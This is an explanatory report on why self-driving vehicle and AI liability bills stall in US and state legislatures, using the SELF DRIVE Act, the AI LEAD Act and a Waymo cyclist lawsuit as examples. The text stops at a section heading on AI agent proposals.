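# Why AI and self-driving liability bills stall in legislatures, and what that suggests for frontier AI safety law

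## What a liability bill does and how a legislature can stop it

A liability bill is a proposed law that would change who must pay for harm, or the conditions under which an injured person can make them pay. Some widen the right to sue, while others narrow it. Members of the US Congress have introduced liability bills for self-driving vehicles since 2017, and legislators in Congress, the states and the European Union have proposed others for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Few have become law. Some observers blame committee chairs and party leaders, who can keep a bill from a vote, and some blame organised interests. Others think sponsors introduce many of these bills to show voters or donors where they stand, or that too few legislators want the change.

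The dispute matters for frontier AI, the most capable AI models, which a small number of developers build. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, under a Republican president, and every committee chair will then change party. If committee chairs are blocking liability bills, new chairs might let a frontier AI safety law through, but they will not be enough if the bills lack votes.

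### The law that already applies

These bills would affect lawsuits like one over a crash in San Francisco. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1537* (2026), the cyclist Jenifer Hanki alleges that on 16 February 2025 a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, stopped beside a marked bike lane at a no-stopping kerb. She says the car gave no warning to its passenger, who opened a rear door into her path, and that a second Waymo had crossed into the lane and left her little room to escape. She reports brain, spinal and soft-tissue injuries. She sued Waymo and Alphabet in San Francisco Superior Court, and the case was still active in June 2026, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

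Her suit belongs to tort law, the rules on wrongful acts that injure other people. With a few large exceptions, tort law is state law, and judges rather than legislatures built most of it, case by case. The most common claim is negligence. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains that a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by acting carelessly, and thereby caused her an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

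If a human was driving, a cyclist could point to the driver's mistake, and the driver's employer would normally be liable for it. Without a driver, she has to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps in how it chose stopping places or tested its door warnings, which is likely to require engineering records and expert witnesses.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Its best-known form is product liability, under which the plaintiff generally has to show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) includes injury to third parties in its definition, so the plaintiff need not be the buyer. McGraw Hill's teaching case *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) gives negligence and product liability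 as the likely claims. A cyclist suing under product liability would still have to prove a defect, and a company that runs its own fleet could argue that it sells rides rather than cars. A bill could remove both problems by making the operator pay for any injury its vehicle causes.

Other bills would change who can enforce a safety rule. Suppose a state required robotaxis to check for cyclists before unlocking a door. If only a state agency could enforce the rule, Hanki would have to rely on the agency to act. A private right of action would let her sue over the breach herself.

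A liability shield protects a company from some lawsuits, often on condition that it follows set rules, in which case lawyers also call it a safe harbour. Under a safe harbour, Waymo might defeat Hanki's claim by showing that its cars had passed an approved test. The U.S. Code currently takes the opposite approach to ordinary vehicles. Compliance with a federal motor vehicle safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the law that judges make.

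Congress could also preempt California law, meaning that federal law would displace state law on the same subject. Depending on how Congress drafts the preemption clause, it might override California's rules on how a robotaxi must be built but leave Hanki's claim for damages alone, or it might end both.

Forced arbitration is a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator and bars the customer from court. It matters more to passengers than to cyclists, because passengers accept terms of service to book a ride, and those terms can include such a clause. A cyclist usually has no contract with the company, so Hanki's lawyers could file a *Complaint for Damages; Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). Bills on forced arbitration would typically stop companies from holding customers to the clause.

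Hanki did not need a new statute to sue. When a liability bill fails, judges continue to apply existing state tort law, and who gains from that depends on the bill. If a strict liability bill fails, an injured cyclist must still prove carelessness or a defect, which is harder than suing under strict liability, but if the failed bill would have shielded the company, she keeps claims that the company wanted to end. The number of failed bills therefore does not show which side has been losing.

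### From introduction to the floor of Congress

A federal bill can stop at many points before any member has to cast a recorded vote on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages a bill usually goes through.

The first is referral. In the House, the Speaker sends each new bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it and designates one as primary. A bill on robotaxi lawsuits might go to both the committee that handles vehicle safety and the one that handles the courts. The Senate normally chooses a single committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, and the chair decides which ones get attention. A chair can stop a bill without a vote by taking no action on it.

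Some bills go next to a subcommittee, a smaller panel that may hold hearings and amend the text. Only the full committee can report a bill to the chamber. A bill can therefore stall without a recorded vote of the full committee if the subcommittee never takes it up or the full committee ignores what the subcommittee approved.

At a hearing, agencies, companies and interested groups testify and members question them. Hearings draw attention from the press and other legislators, but members do not vote on the bill there. A bill can stall after its hearing, and it can also advance without one.

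At a markup, the committee amends the bill and votes on it. The chair normally chooses the text, which can be the bill as introduced or a new draft. This may be the first time members have to vote by name, and the committee's report lists any recorded votes. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the bill, so when there is no markup, an outsider cannot tell whether the chair blocked a bill that would have passed or declined to hold a vote that the bill would have lost.

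A bill can also stall after a favourable committee vote. The committee "orders" the bill reported at the markup, but a House bill counts as reported only once the committee files it, which can take some time. The bill then joins a calendar, a list of bills that the chamber may take up, and many bills never leave it.

In the House, majority party leaders largely decide which bills on the calendar the House considers. They bring up most bills under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires approval by two-thirds of those voting. A contested liability bill would more likely need a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill. Special rules come from the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four. If leaders arrange neither, the bill stops without a vote.

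Senate leaders have weaker tools. The majority leader usually moves to take up a bill, but in modern practice the Senate votes on that motion only if three-fifths of its members, usually 60, agree to end debate. Opponents can insist on the same threshold again before the final vote, which itself needs only a simple majority. The leader can avoid the first threshold by getting unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. When a senator warns the leader of an objection in advance and the leader holds off, this is called a hold. Because trying to end debate requires a vote and a hold does not, a leader who expects to lose can spare colleagues the vote by not trying.

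When one chamber passes a bill, the other does not have to act on it. Both must pass the same text before it goes to the president, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

### Ways round a committee

House members can try to force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition. *The Discharge Rule in the House*, Richard Beth's 2015 report for the Congressional Research Service, explains that 218 members, a majority of the House, must sign. The motion to discharge then waits at least seven legislative days, the days on which the House meets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House*, a member who signed must next announce the intention to offer the motion, and the Speaker picks a time within two legislative days. Nobody can offer a discharge motion in the last six days of a session.

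During the waiting period, leaders can regain control through the Rules Committee, which, as Beth explained, can persuade the House to adopt a different special rule for the same bill. Majority-party members who sign the petition also defy their own leaders. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service described the procedure as difficult by design and seldom successful.

In the Senate, a bill can skip committee by unanimous consent or by a series of procedural steps that put it directly on the calendar. Neither route helps a disputed bill much, because a single objection blocks consent and a bill on the calendar still has to be brought to the floor.

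Sponsors can also attach their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as an annual funding bill. The Senate mostly allows amendments on unrelated subjects until it votes to limit debate. The House requires amendments to be germane, meaning on the subject of the bill, unless a special rule waives the requirement. Negotiators from the two chambers can then keep the provision in a conference report, the compromise text that both chambers vote on and neither can amend. Members vote on the whole package, so a liability provision can become law without a separate recorded vote. Negotiators can also drop it without one.

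A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. The present Congress ends in early January 2027. A sponsor who wants to try again after that must introduce a new bill, which starts at committee referral no matter how far the old one got.

### How state legislatures do it

In Rhode Island, a committee can stop a bill by voting to hold it "for further study". On paper, a sponsor there has a stronger position than a member of Congress. The Rhode Island House of Representatives' *Adopting the Rules of the House of Representatives* (2025) entitles a House sponsor who asks in writing to a hearing within 30 calendar days, with some exceptions, and to "consideration" of the bill before the deadline for committee action. But consideration means a majority vote on any one of five motions, and one of them recommends holding the bill for further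 study. Chairs must bring other committee actions to the floor within two weeks, and members can ask the committee to reconsider its other votes, but neither rule covers a bill held for study. Committee tallies are public, though a member who votes to hold a bill has not formally opposed it.

Committees use the motion routinely. The bill-tracking service Plural lists it on 27 February 2025 for bills on redistricting, administrative procedure and the state's environment department. In January 2025 a resolution proposed letting each member bring back up to three held bills. Two days later a committee held that resolution for further study (FastDemocracy, *House Resolution Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives*, 2025). The sponsor of a held bill can still circulate a discharge petition, but only after the fiftieth legislative day and only once per bill in a session. The petition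 needs 38 signatures, a majority of the House.

In each house of the California Legislature, bills that the Legislature's lawyers mark as fiscal go to an appropriations committee, which places the vast majority of them in a "suspense file", according to Capitol Weekly's *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process*. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025 and 2026 apply the suspense file to any bill that would affect the state's General Fund or private funds by at least $50,000 in a single year, or special funds by at least $150,000. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* generally use a threshold of $150,000 for every fund. A liability bill that gave a state agency or the courts more work could easily meet either committee's threshold.

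The vote that puts a bill in the suspense file is public. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2025) for 5 May lists many bills placed there by seven votes to none. A bill then stays in the file unless the committee or the full Senate acts to remove it. The Assembly committee returns to its own file before the fiscal deadline, at a hearing that allows votes but no testimony. CalMatters (2025), a news site, asked a legislator named Jackson, whose child tax credit bill was held in the suspense file, whether he knew who was responsible. "You don't know in many cases," he said. Other Democrats have also accused Governor Gavin Newsom's administration of inflating cost estimates to kill health bills, but the administration has insisted that the estimates were accurate.

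Many states also set a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must pass the chamber where it began. Virginia's two houses set theirs by resolution at the start of each session, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *legislative process* page. In 2026 it fell on 18 February, five weeks after the session opened, according to VCU's *Virginia Legislative Dates*. Virginia's committees have an earlier deadline. The Virginia Legislative Information System's *Glossary of Legislative Terms* lists "No Action Taken" as a committee action, meaning that nobody makes a motion and the bill dies when the deadline passes.

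More than half of the states soften this with carryover, which keeps a bill alive from the first year of a two-year session into the second, according to the bill-tracking firm MultiState. Virginia allows it only from even-numbered years to odd ones. Under the California Constitution, a bill from the first year must pass its original house by 31 January of the second, or that house can no longer act on it. Carryover may only delay a bill's failure. Kacy Lee of VCU Capital News Service reported in 2026 that Virginia's House clerk, Paul Nardo, expected most carried-over bills to die unless legislators acted by a November deadline. Lee also reported that only one House committee typically meets in the off-season.

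Legislators can sometimes advance a bill after the usual deadlines. In Iowa, MultiState notes, they send it to the appropriations or tax committees, which are exempt from the deadlines, and Washington State makes a similar exception for bills certified as necessary to implement the budget.

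## Self-driving vehicle bills in Congress, 2017 to 2026

Members of Congress have been trying to pass a national law on self-driving vehicles since 2017. Their bills, which mainly concerned safety, would have directed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, to write rules for driverless cars, and would have limited the rules that states could write on the same subject. Liability became an issue because of this preemption of state rules. Trial lawyers, consumer groups and many Democrats wanted to be sure that injured people could still sue, and some would support a bill only if it banned forced arbitration. Britain, by contrast, passed a law in 2018 whose main purpose was to settle who pays after a crash.

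### The House and Senate bills of 2017

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the first SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388). It would have stopped states from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, while leaving them in charge of registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law. It would also have let NHTSA exempt up to 100,000 vehicles a year per manufacturer, instead of 2,500, from standards written for vehicles with human drivers. People injured in a crash would have kept their common-law claims, but the bill did not restrict forced arbitration. It excluded heavy trucks, as the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, had wanted.

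The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 54 votes to 0 in July 2017. On 6 September the House passed it under suspension of the rules by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. No later bill on self-driving passenger cars has got as far.

The Senate's version was the AV START Act (S. 1885), from John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. It set a lower cap on exemptions than the House bill and also had a preemption clause. The Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on 4 October 2017, less than a week after Thune introduced it, but the full Senate never voted on it.

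Republicans held only 51 Senate seats in 2018, so a disputed bill needed Democratic votes. Several Democrats opposed this one, including Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey. In March 2018 they objected that the bill would displace state safety rules even if NHTSA never wrote federal ones. That month an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, which made it harder for the sponsors to argue that the technology was ready.

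Opponents also wanted protection against forced arbitration, because companies were about to offer the public driverless rides through phone apps. In December 2018 the sponsors circulated a revised text that limited forced arbitration in injury cases, and they tried to attach it to the year-end spending bill. The attempt failed, and the AV START Act lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. It is hard to judge whether the arbitration offer would have won over enough objectors, since they also had complaints about safety and preemption, and the Senate never held a vote that tested this.

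### The attempts of 2019 to 2024

Democrats took control of the House and its Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2019. Staff from both parties on that committee and the Senate Commerce Committee then tried to write a joint bill. They circulated parts of a draft, and a House subcommittee held a hearing in February 2020, but the draft never reached a markup. Preemption and arbitration were among the hardest issues to settle. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, pushed for a ban on forced arbitration, and manufacturers opposed it.

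Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act again in September 2020, near the end of the session, and once more in June 2021 as H.R. 3711. The House took no action on the 2021 bill, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026), a blogger's notes on new legislation. Thune and Peters proposed a narrower measure in May 2021, as an amendment to a technology bill. The amendment centred on the exemption limit and did not get a committee vote either.

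Republicans controlled the House again in 2023 and 2024. A subcommittee held a hearing on discussion drafts in July 2023, but the same blogger could find no bill from that Congress resembling the one Latta introduced in 2026. These proposals went six years without a House committee vote, and each party chaired the committee for part of that time.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

In January 2026 Latta and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a new discussion draft centered on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. A manufacturer would write one for each version of its driving system, certify it without prior approval from NHTSA, and hand it over on request. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard setting these requirements.

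In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce any law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the making or selling of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case. According to Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, this would override much of what states and cities have done about self-driving vehicles. The clause covered only manufacture, sale and introduction into commerce, so the firm thought a state might still regulate vehicles already on its roads, for example by revoking an operating licence.

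The day before the draft's first hearing, consumer and safety groups criticised it in a letter to the subcommittee's leaders on behalf of more than a dozen organisations, including Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety (Schmidtke, Brooks, Doroshow and colleagues, 2026, *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice*). They argued that preemption normally protects a federal rule from conflicting state rules, but the draft would let a company trigger preemption with a document it had written and graded itself, before any federal performance standard existed.

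Three of their complaints concerned lawsuits. One was about the draft's savings clause, which lists what is not preempted. They called its wording "extremely ambiguous" and feared that companies would use it to defeat state negligence and product liability claims. That fear had a precedent in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which a woman injured in a crash sued because her car had no driver's airbag. The vehicle safety statute already contained the sentence preserving liability at common law, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law preempted her claim because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

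The groups also objected that the draft did not prohibit forced arbitration. They pointed out that Waymo already used forced arbitration clauses and that its partner Uber had defended them for years. In 2002, Congress stopped manufacturers from imposing arbitration on car dealers without the dealers' consent, and the groups wanted customers to have the same protection.

They also objected to the draft's definition of the driver as the automated system, meaning its hardware and software. They argued that a court cannot hold software responsible for negligence, so the law should name the manufacturer instead. The definition could matter more than arbitration to an injured cyclist like Jenifer Hanki, because she would need a legal person who owed her a driver's duty of care.

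Michael Brooks, who signed the letter for the Center for Auto Safety, repeated most of this in his testimony at the 13 January hearing. Brooks (2026) asked the subcommittee to forbid binding arbitration in consumer contracts and to keep existing rights under state and common law.

Business groups mostly backed the draft. In its *Letter for the Record* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly supported a measure that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". An industry group representing Waymo pushed for the bill and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

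Latta introduced the bill as H.R. 7390 on 5 February. According to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk, it would let states keep their authority over traffic, insurance and consumer protection, and a company that complied with the federal rules could still be liable at common law. If so, a safety case would not shield the company from liability. Under *Geier*, though, a clause preserving common-law liability does not rule out every preemption defence, and it would not free a passenger from a contract that requires arbitration.

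On 10 February the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11. Every Democrat on the panel voted no, including Dingell, who had withdrawn her sponsorship. The eleven cosponsors listed on FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* are all Republicans. According to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, the subcommittee approved the other 11 bills on the agenda by voice vote, so Democrats were not refusing to cooperate on vehicle legislation in general.

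In her prepared remarks for the markup, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Dingell, 2026), Dingell did not explain her withdrawal. She called for strong oversight of automated vehicles and warned that delay was helping China. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that at the markup she still predicted "a bipartisan AV framework signed into law". The outlet attributed the votes against the bill to preemption and to data-reporting requirements that some saw as weak. At the January hearing, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked for more data on cars that stop unexpectedly, after Waymo vehicles blocked traffic during a blackout in San Francisco.

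Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blamed the lawyers. They and the companies both have a stake in the outcome, and two organised sides can block each other. But the reasons reported for the February vote were about state power and crash data, not arbitration. An arbitration ban might have been necessary to win Democratic votes, but not enough on its own.

The bill's contents also suggest that liability was a side issue for its sponsors. The summary of H.R. 7390 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican staff memo to members, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), covers safety cases, steering wheels, crash reports and commercial testing but does not mention lawsuits.

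The U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 10050, would prohibit common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond what federal safety standards require. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the bill on 6 August, and it applies to motor vehicles generally. Members voting on it would be deciding who can sue, whereas a member could oppose the SELF DRIVE Act over crash data without objecting to how it treats lawsuits. The history of the SELF DRIVE Act is therefore weak evidence about how a bill like Flood's would do.

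### Driverless trucks in the highway bill

A different House committee had a much easier time with driverless trucks. Energy and Commerce handles vehicle design and safety, while Transportation and Infrastructure handles how commercial vehicles operate. In May 2026 the Transportation and Infrastructure chair, Missouri Republican Sam Graves, and the committee's senior Democrat, Rick Larsen of Washington State, introduced the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) (National Association of Counties [NACo], 2026). The bill would authorise $580 billion over five years for roads, bridges, transit and rail, and one subtitle would create the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles.

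The committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the subtitle in detail, although only the committee, not the full House, had passed it. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a performance standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. The SELF DRIVE Act also includes a safety case, but Sidley's summary of the January draft doesn't mention a fixed comparison with human drivers.

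Several provisions would protect drivers' jobs or address safety concerns. A vehicle would need a human operator on board if it carried hazardous materials that require warning placards, or mainly carried children. Remote drivers would need the proper licences and would have to work in the United States. A committee including unions, insurers, police and safety advocates would recommend further rules, among them limits on how many trucks one remote worker may supervise. Grants would fund training for drivers and mechanics.

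The subtitle would confirm that the existing federal preemption of state laws on commercial vehicle safety also covers automated vehicles. This would change less than the SELF DRIVE Act, which would take away powers that states now use. Peters and her colleagues list no provision on lawsuits or arbitration. Arbitration probably matters less for freight, because the people most likely to be hurt by a driverless lorry are other road users rather than its operator's customers.

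The 62 to 2 vote is still weak evidence of how many members like the truck provisions themselves. The package also pays for roads in their districts, so a member who disliked one subtitle had good reasons to vote yes. The SELF DRIVE Act, by contrast, was considered in February with no highway money attached.

Energy and Commerce leaders hoped to change that. At the February markup the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, called the highway legislation due by 30 September "a time limit we're trying to meet". On 21 May his committee approved its own contribution to that legislation, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1, as recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026), but the act contained no major provisions on autonomous vehicles. Peters and her colleagues wrote in June that committee leaders still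 meant to get the SELF DRIVE Act into the final highway package, and that the Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on a bill covering both cars and trucks.

*Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported in July that the package had been delayed and would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. The leaders of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee blamed their own delay on the number of committees that share jurisdiction over the bill (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). Congress extended the existing highway law to 11 December 2026 (Wilson, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, 2026).

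As of the start of December 2026, neither bill has become law. The SELF DRIVE Act has not moved since the subcommittee vote in February and still needs a markup in the full committee. BUILD America 250 has cleared its committee but has not reached the House floor. Both will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

The truck provisions are more likely than the SELF DRIVE Act to return in something like their present form. After the November elections, campaigners for transport reform urged Democrats to drop the highway bill and write a new one. Larsen, who is likely to chair the Transportation Committee, told Politico that he would not be "starting from scratch" because there was no time (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Democrats on Energy and Commerce have no comparable text to work from. Frank Pallone, their senior member,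 said in February that getting the SELF DRIVE Act right would take time, and he and every other Democrat on the subcommittee had just voted against the only version available.

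## AI liability bills in Congress, the states and the European Union

Lawsuits were mostly a complication for the sponsors of the self-driving bills, but legislators have also proposed AI bills whose main purpose is to change who can sue and what they have to prove. The table lists the most prominent of these that had not become law by the start of December 2026. "Widens" means that a bill would make it easier for injured people to recover money, and "narrows" means that it would make it harder.

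| Bill | Year | What it would change | Last stage reached | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (US Senate) | 2023 | Stop AI firms using an internet immunity law as a defence | Senate committee; a request to pass it without a vote failed | Widens |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | 2025 | Shield developers whose tools professionals use | Introduced | Narrows |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | 2025 | Create federal product liability claims for AI | Referred to Senate Judiciary | Widens |
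| DEFIANCE Act (US Congress) | 2025 | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them | Passed Senate, January 2026 | Widens |
| Hawley–Murphy bill on AI agents (US Senate) | 2026 | Make developers and users liable for reckless conduct that leads to hacking | Introduced | Widens, if state claims survive |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | 2026 | Make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Draft | Widens |
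| S 358 (Rhode Island) | 2025 | Impose strict liability for some injuries to non-users | Senate committee | Widens |
| SB 813 (California) | 2025 | Give certified developers a defence in injury suits | Senate Appropriations | Narrows |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | 2026 | Shield frontier developers from suits over very large harms | Introduced in Senate; not enacted | Narrows |
| A5607 (New Jersey) | 2026 | Treat chatbots as products, with strict liability | Assembly Appropriations | Widens |
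| AI Liability Directive (European Union) | 2022 | Make fault and causation easier to prove | Withdrawn, 2025 | Widens |

Some of these bills are still pending. Those before Congress lapse in early January 2027, but New Jersey's legislative session runs until January 2028.

### Section 230 and the RISE Act

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993). Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied, so a social network can usually defeat a lawsuit over a user's defamatory post. The bill would have removed that defence in cases about generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content.

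A chatbot composes its own answers, so Section 230 may not protect its maker even without the bill. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the provision, have said it does not. The bill might therefore have settled that question in favour of injured people without giving them a new claim. They would still have had to prove carelessness, a defect or some other wrong under state law.

The Senate Commerce Committee did not act on the bill. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, objected. His objection blocked the request without a vote, so it does not show how much support the bill had. The bill lapsed in January 2025. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, went further and released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according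 to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

In June 2025, Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act (S. 2081), which would limit developers' liability for AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. If a doctor relies on an AI tool to read a scan and misses a tumour, the patient can currently sue the doctor for malpractice and could also try a product liability claim against the developer. Under the RISE Act, the developer would be immune if it had met certain conditions, mainly publishing documents on how it tested the model, where the model fails and how it is meant to behave. The patient could still sue the doctor.

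NBC News reported that the shield would not protect developers who act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct, or apply to self-driving vehicles. Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when a trained professional is using the tool. On 3 August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill's status as introduced. Lummis did not seek re-election and leaves the Senate in January, so another member would have to take the bill up.

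### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) is the most detailed federal bill. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it with Hawley on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim for the harm they cause.

The classification matters because companies have argued that software, or at least the words it produces, is not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI. That was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, but the bill would settle the question nationwide.

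The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, defines an AI system as software that can make or help make predictions, recommendations or decisions by "algorithmic or computational methods". This definition is wide enough to include a robotaxi's driving system and probably a simple credit-scoring formula. The bill's definition of harm includes physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish.

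To win against a developer, an injured person would have to prove causation and one of four things: that the developer was careless in designing the system, that it was careless in the instructions and warnings it gave, that the system did not live up to an express promise, or that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold or distributed. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care".

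Design claims would probably be the hardest to prove. The claimant would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". For an AI model, this could mean showing that other training data or more testing would have prevented the behaviour, and the company would hold most of the evidence. The bill would help the claimant by letting a court infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects. It also defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, which would make it harder for a developer to argue that nobody had designed the behaviour.

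The text leaves some doubt about how much a claimant would have to prove. It requires an alternative design for the careless design claim, but nothing in it extends that requirement to the strict liability claim. A claimant might use strict liability to avoid the requirement, and courts would have to decide whether she could.

The bill would give developers some defences. A developer would not have to warn about risks that it could not reasonably have foreseen or that were open and obvious, though the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. It would also not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a customer's unauthorised change to the system. Compliance with a safety regulation could count in the developer's favour but would not defeat a claim. Breaking a regulation would automatically make the system defective with respect to the risk the regulation addressed.

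A deployer, meaning a person or company that uses or operates the system, would usually be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool and used it as intended could ask the court to drop the hospital from the case. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital could be liable in its place and would then have to try to recover the money itself. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering their systems there.

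Under the bill, Jenifer Hanki, the cyclist in the Waymo case, could sue Waymo in federal court for careless design. Waymo would count as a developer, even though it sells rides rather than cars, because it designs its driving system for its own commercial use. The strict liability claim might be harder, because it concerns the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and Waymo could argue that it never sold or distributed the system.

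The bill also appears to cover forced arbitration, the issue that divided the two sides in the self-driving debate. It would forbid contract terms that waive any right or rule out any "forum or procedure". But that provision does not use the word "arbitration", and the Supreme Court has required Congress to speak clearly before it sets aside the Federal Arbitration Act, so companies could argue that the ban does not cover arbitration.

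Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. Most people would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Federal law would displace state law only where the two conflicted, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, by contrast, would take powers away from the states.

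The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law if the lawsuit began afterwards. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) questioned whether this was fair. It also questioned how well product liability fits systems that may keep learning, because a claimant has to identify a defect that existed at the time of sale. Some critics thought the bill would stifle innovation, and others found its standards too vague.

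The Durbin-Hawley bill, which would let victims sue AI companies, has an unusual mix of supporters. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists endorsements from child-safety groups, the AI company Bria AI, and the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group that had pushed for a ban on forced arbitration in the self-driving bills. Yet the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation of state legislators and businesses, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

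This support has not moved the bill. BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and in August 2026 Steptoe still listed its status as introduced. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, names four cosponsors. Hawley was an original cosponsor, and Blackburn, Vermont Democrat Peter Welch and Maine independent Angus King joined in March 2026.

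Another bill from Durbin and Hawley did better in the same committee. Their STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue companies that host images of the abuse, won unanimous approval in June 2025, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). The committee was evidently willing to widen the right to sue technology companies. But few senators want to vote against a bill to help abused children, and this one would affect far fewer businesses than a bill covering almost all decision-making software.

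Durbin, the AI LEAD Act's lead sponsor, did not run in 2026, and his term ends in early January, just as his party takes control of the Senate. As the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, he would probably have become its chair again. Hawley, Welch and King remain in the Senate, and any of them could reintroduce the bill.

### Proposals on AI agents in autumn 2026

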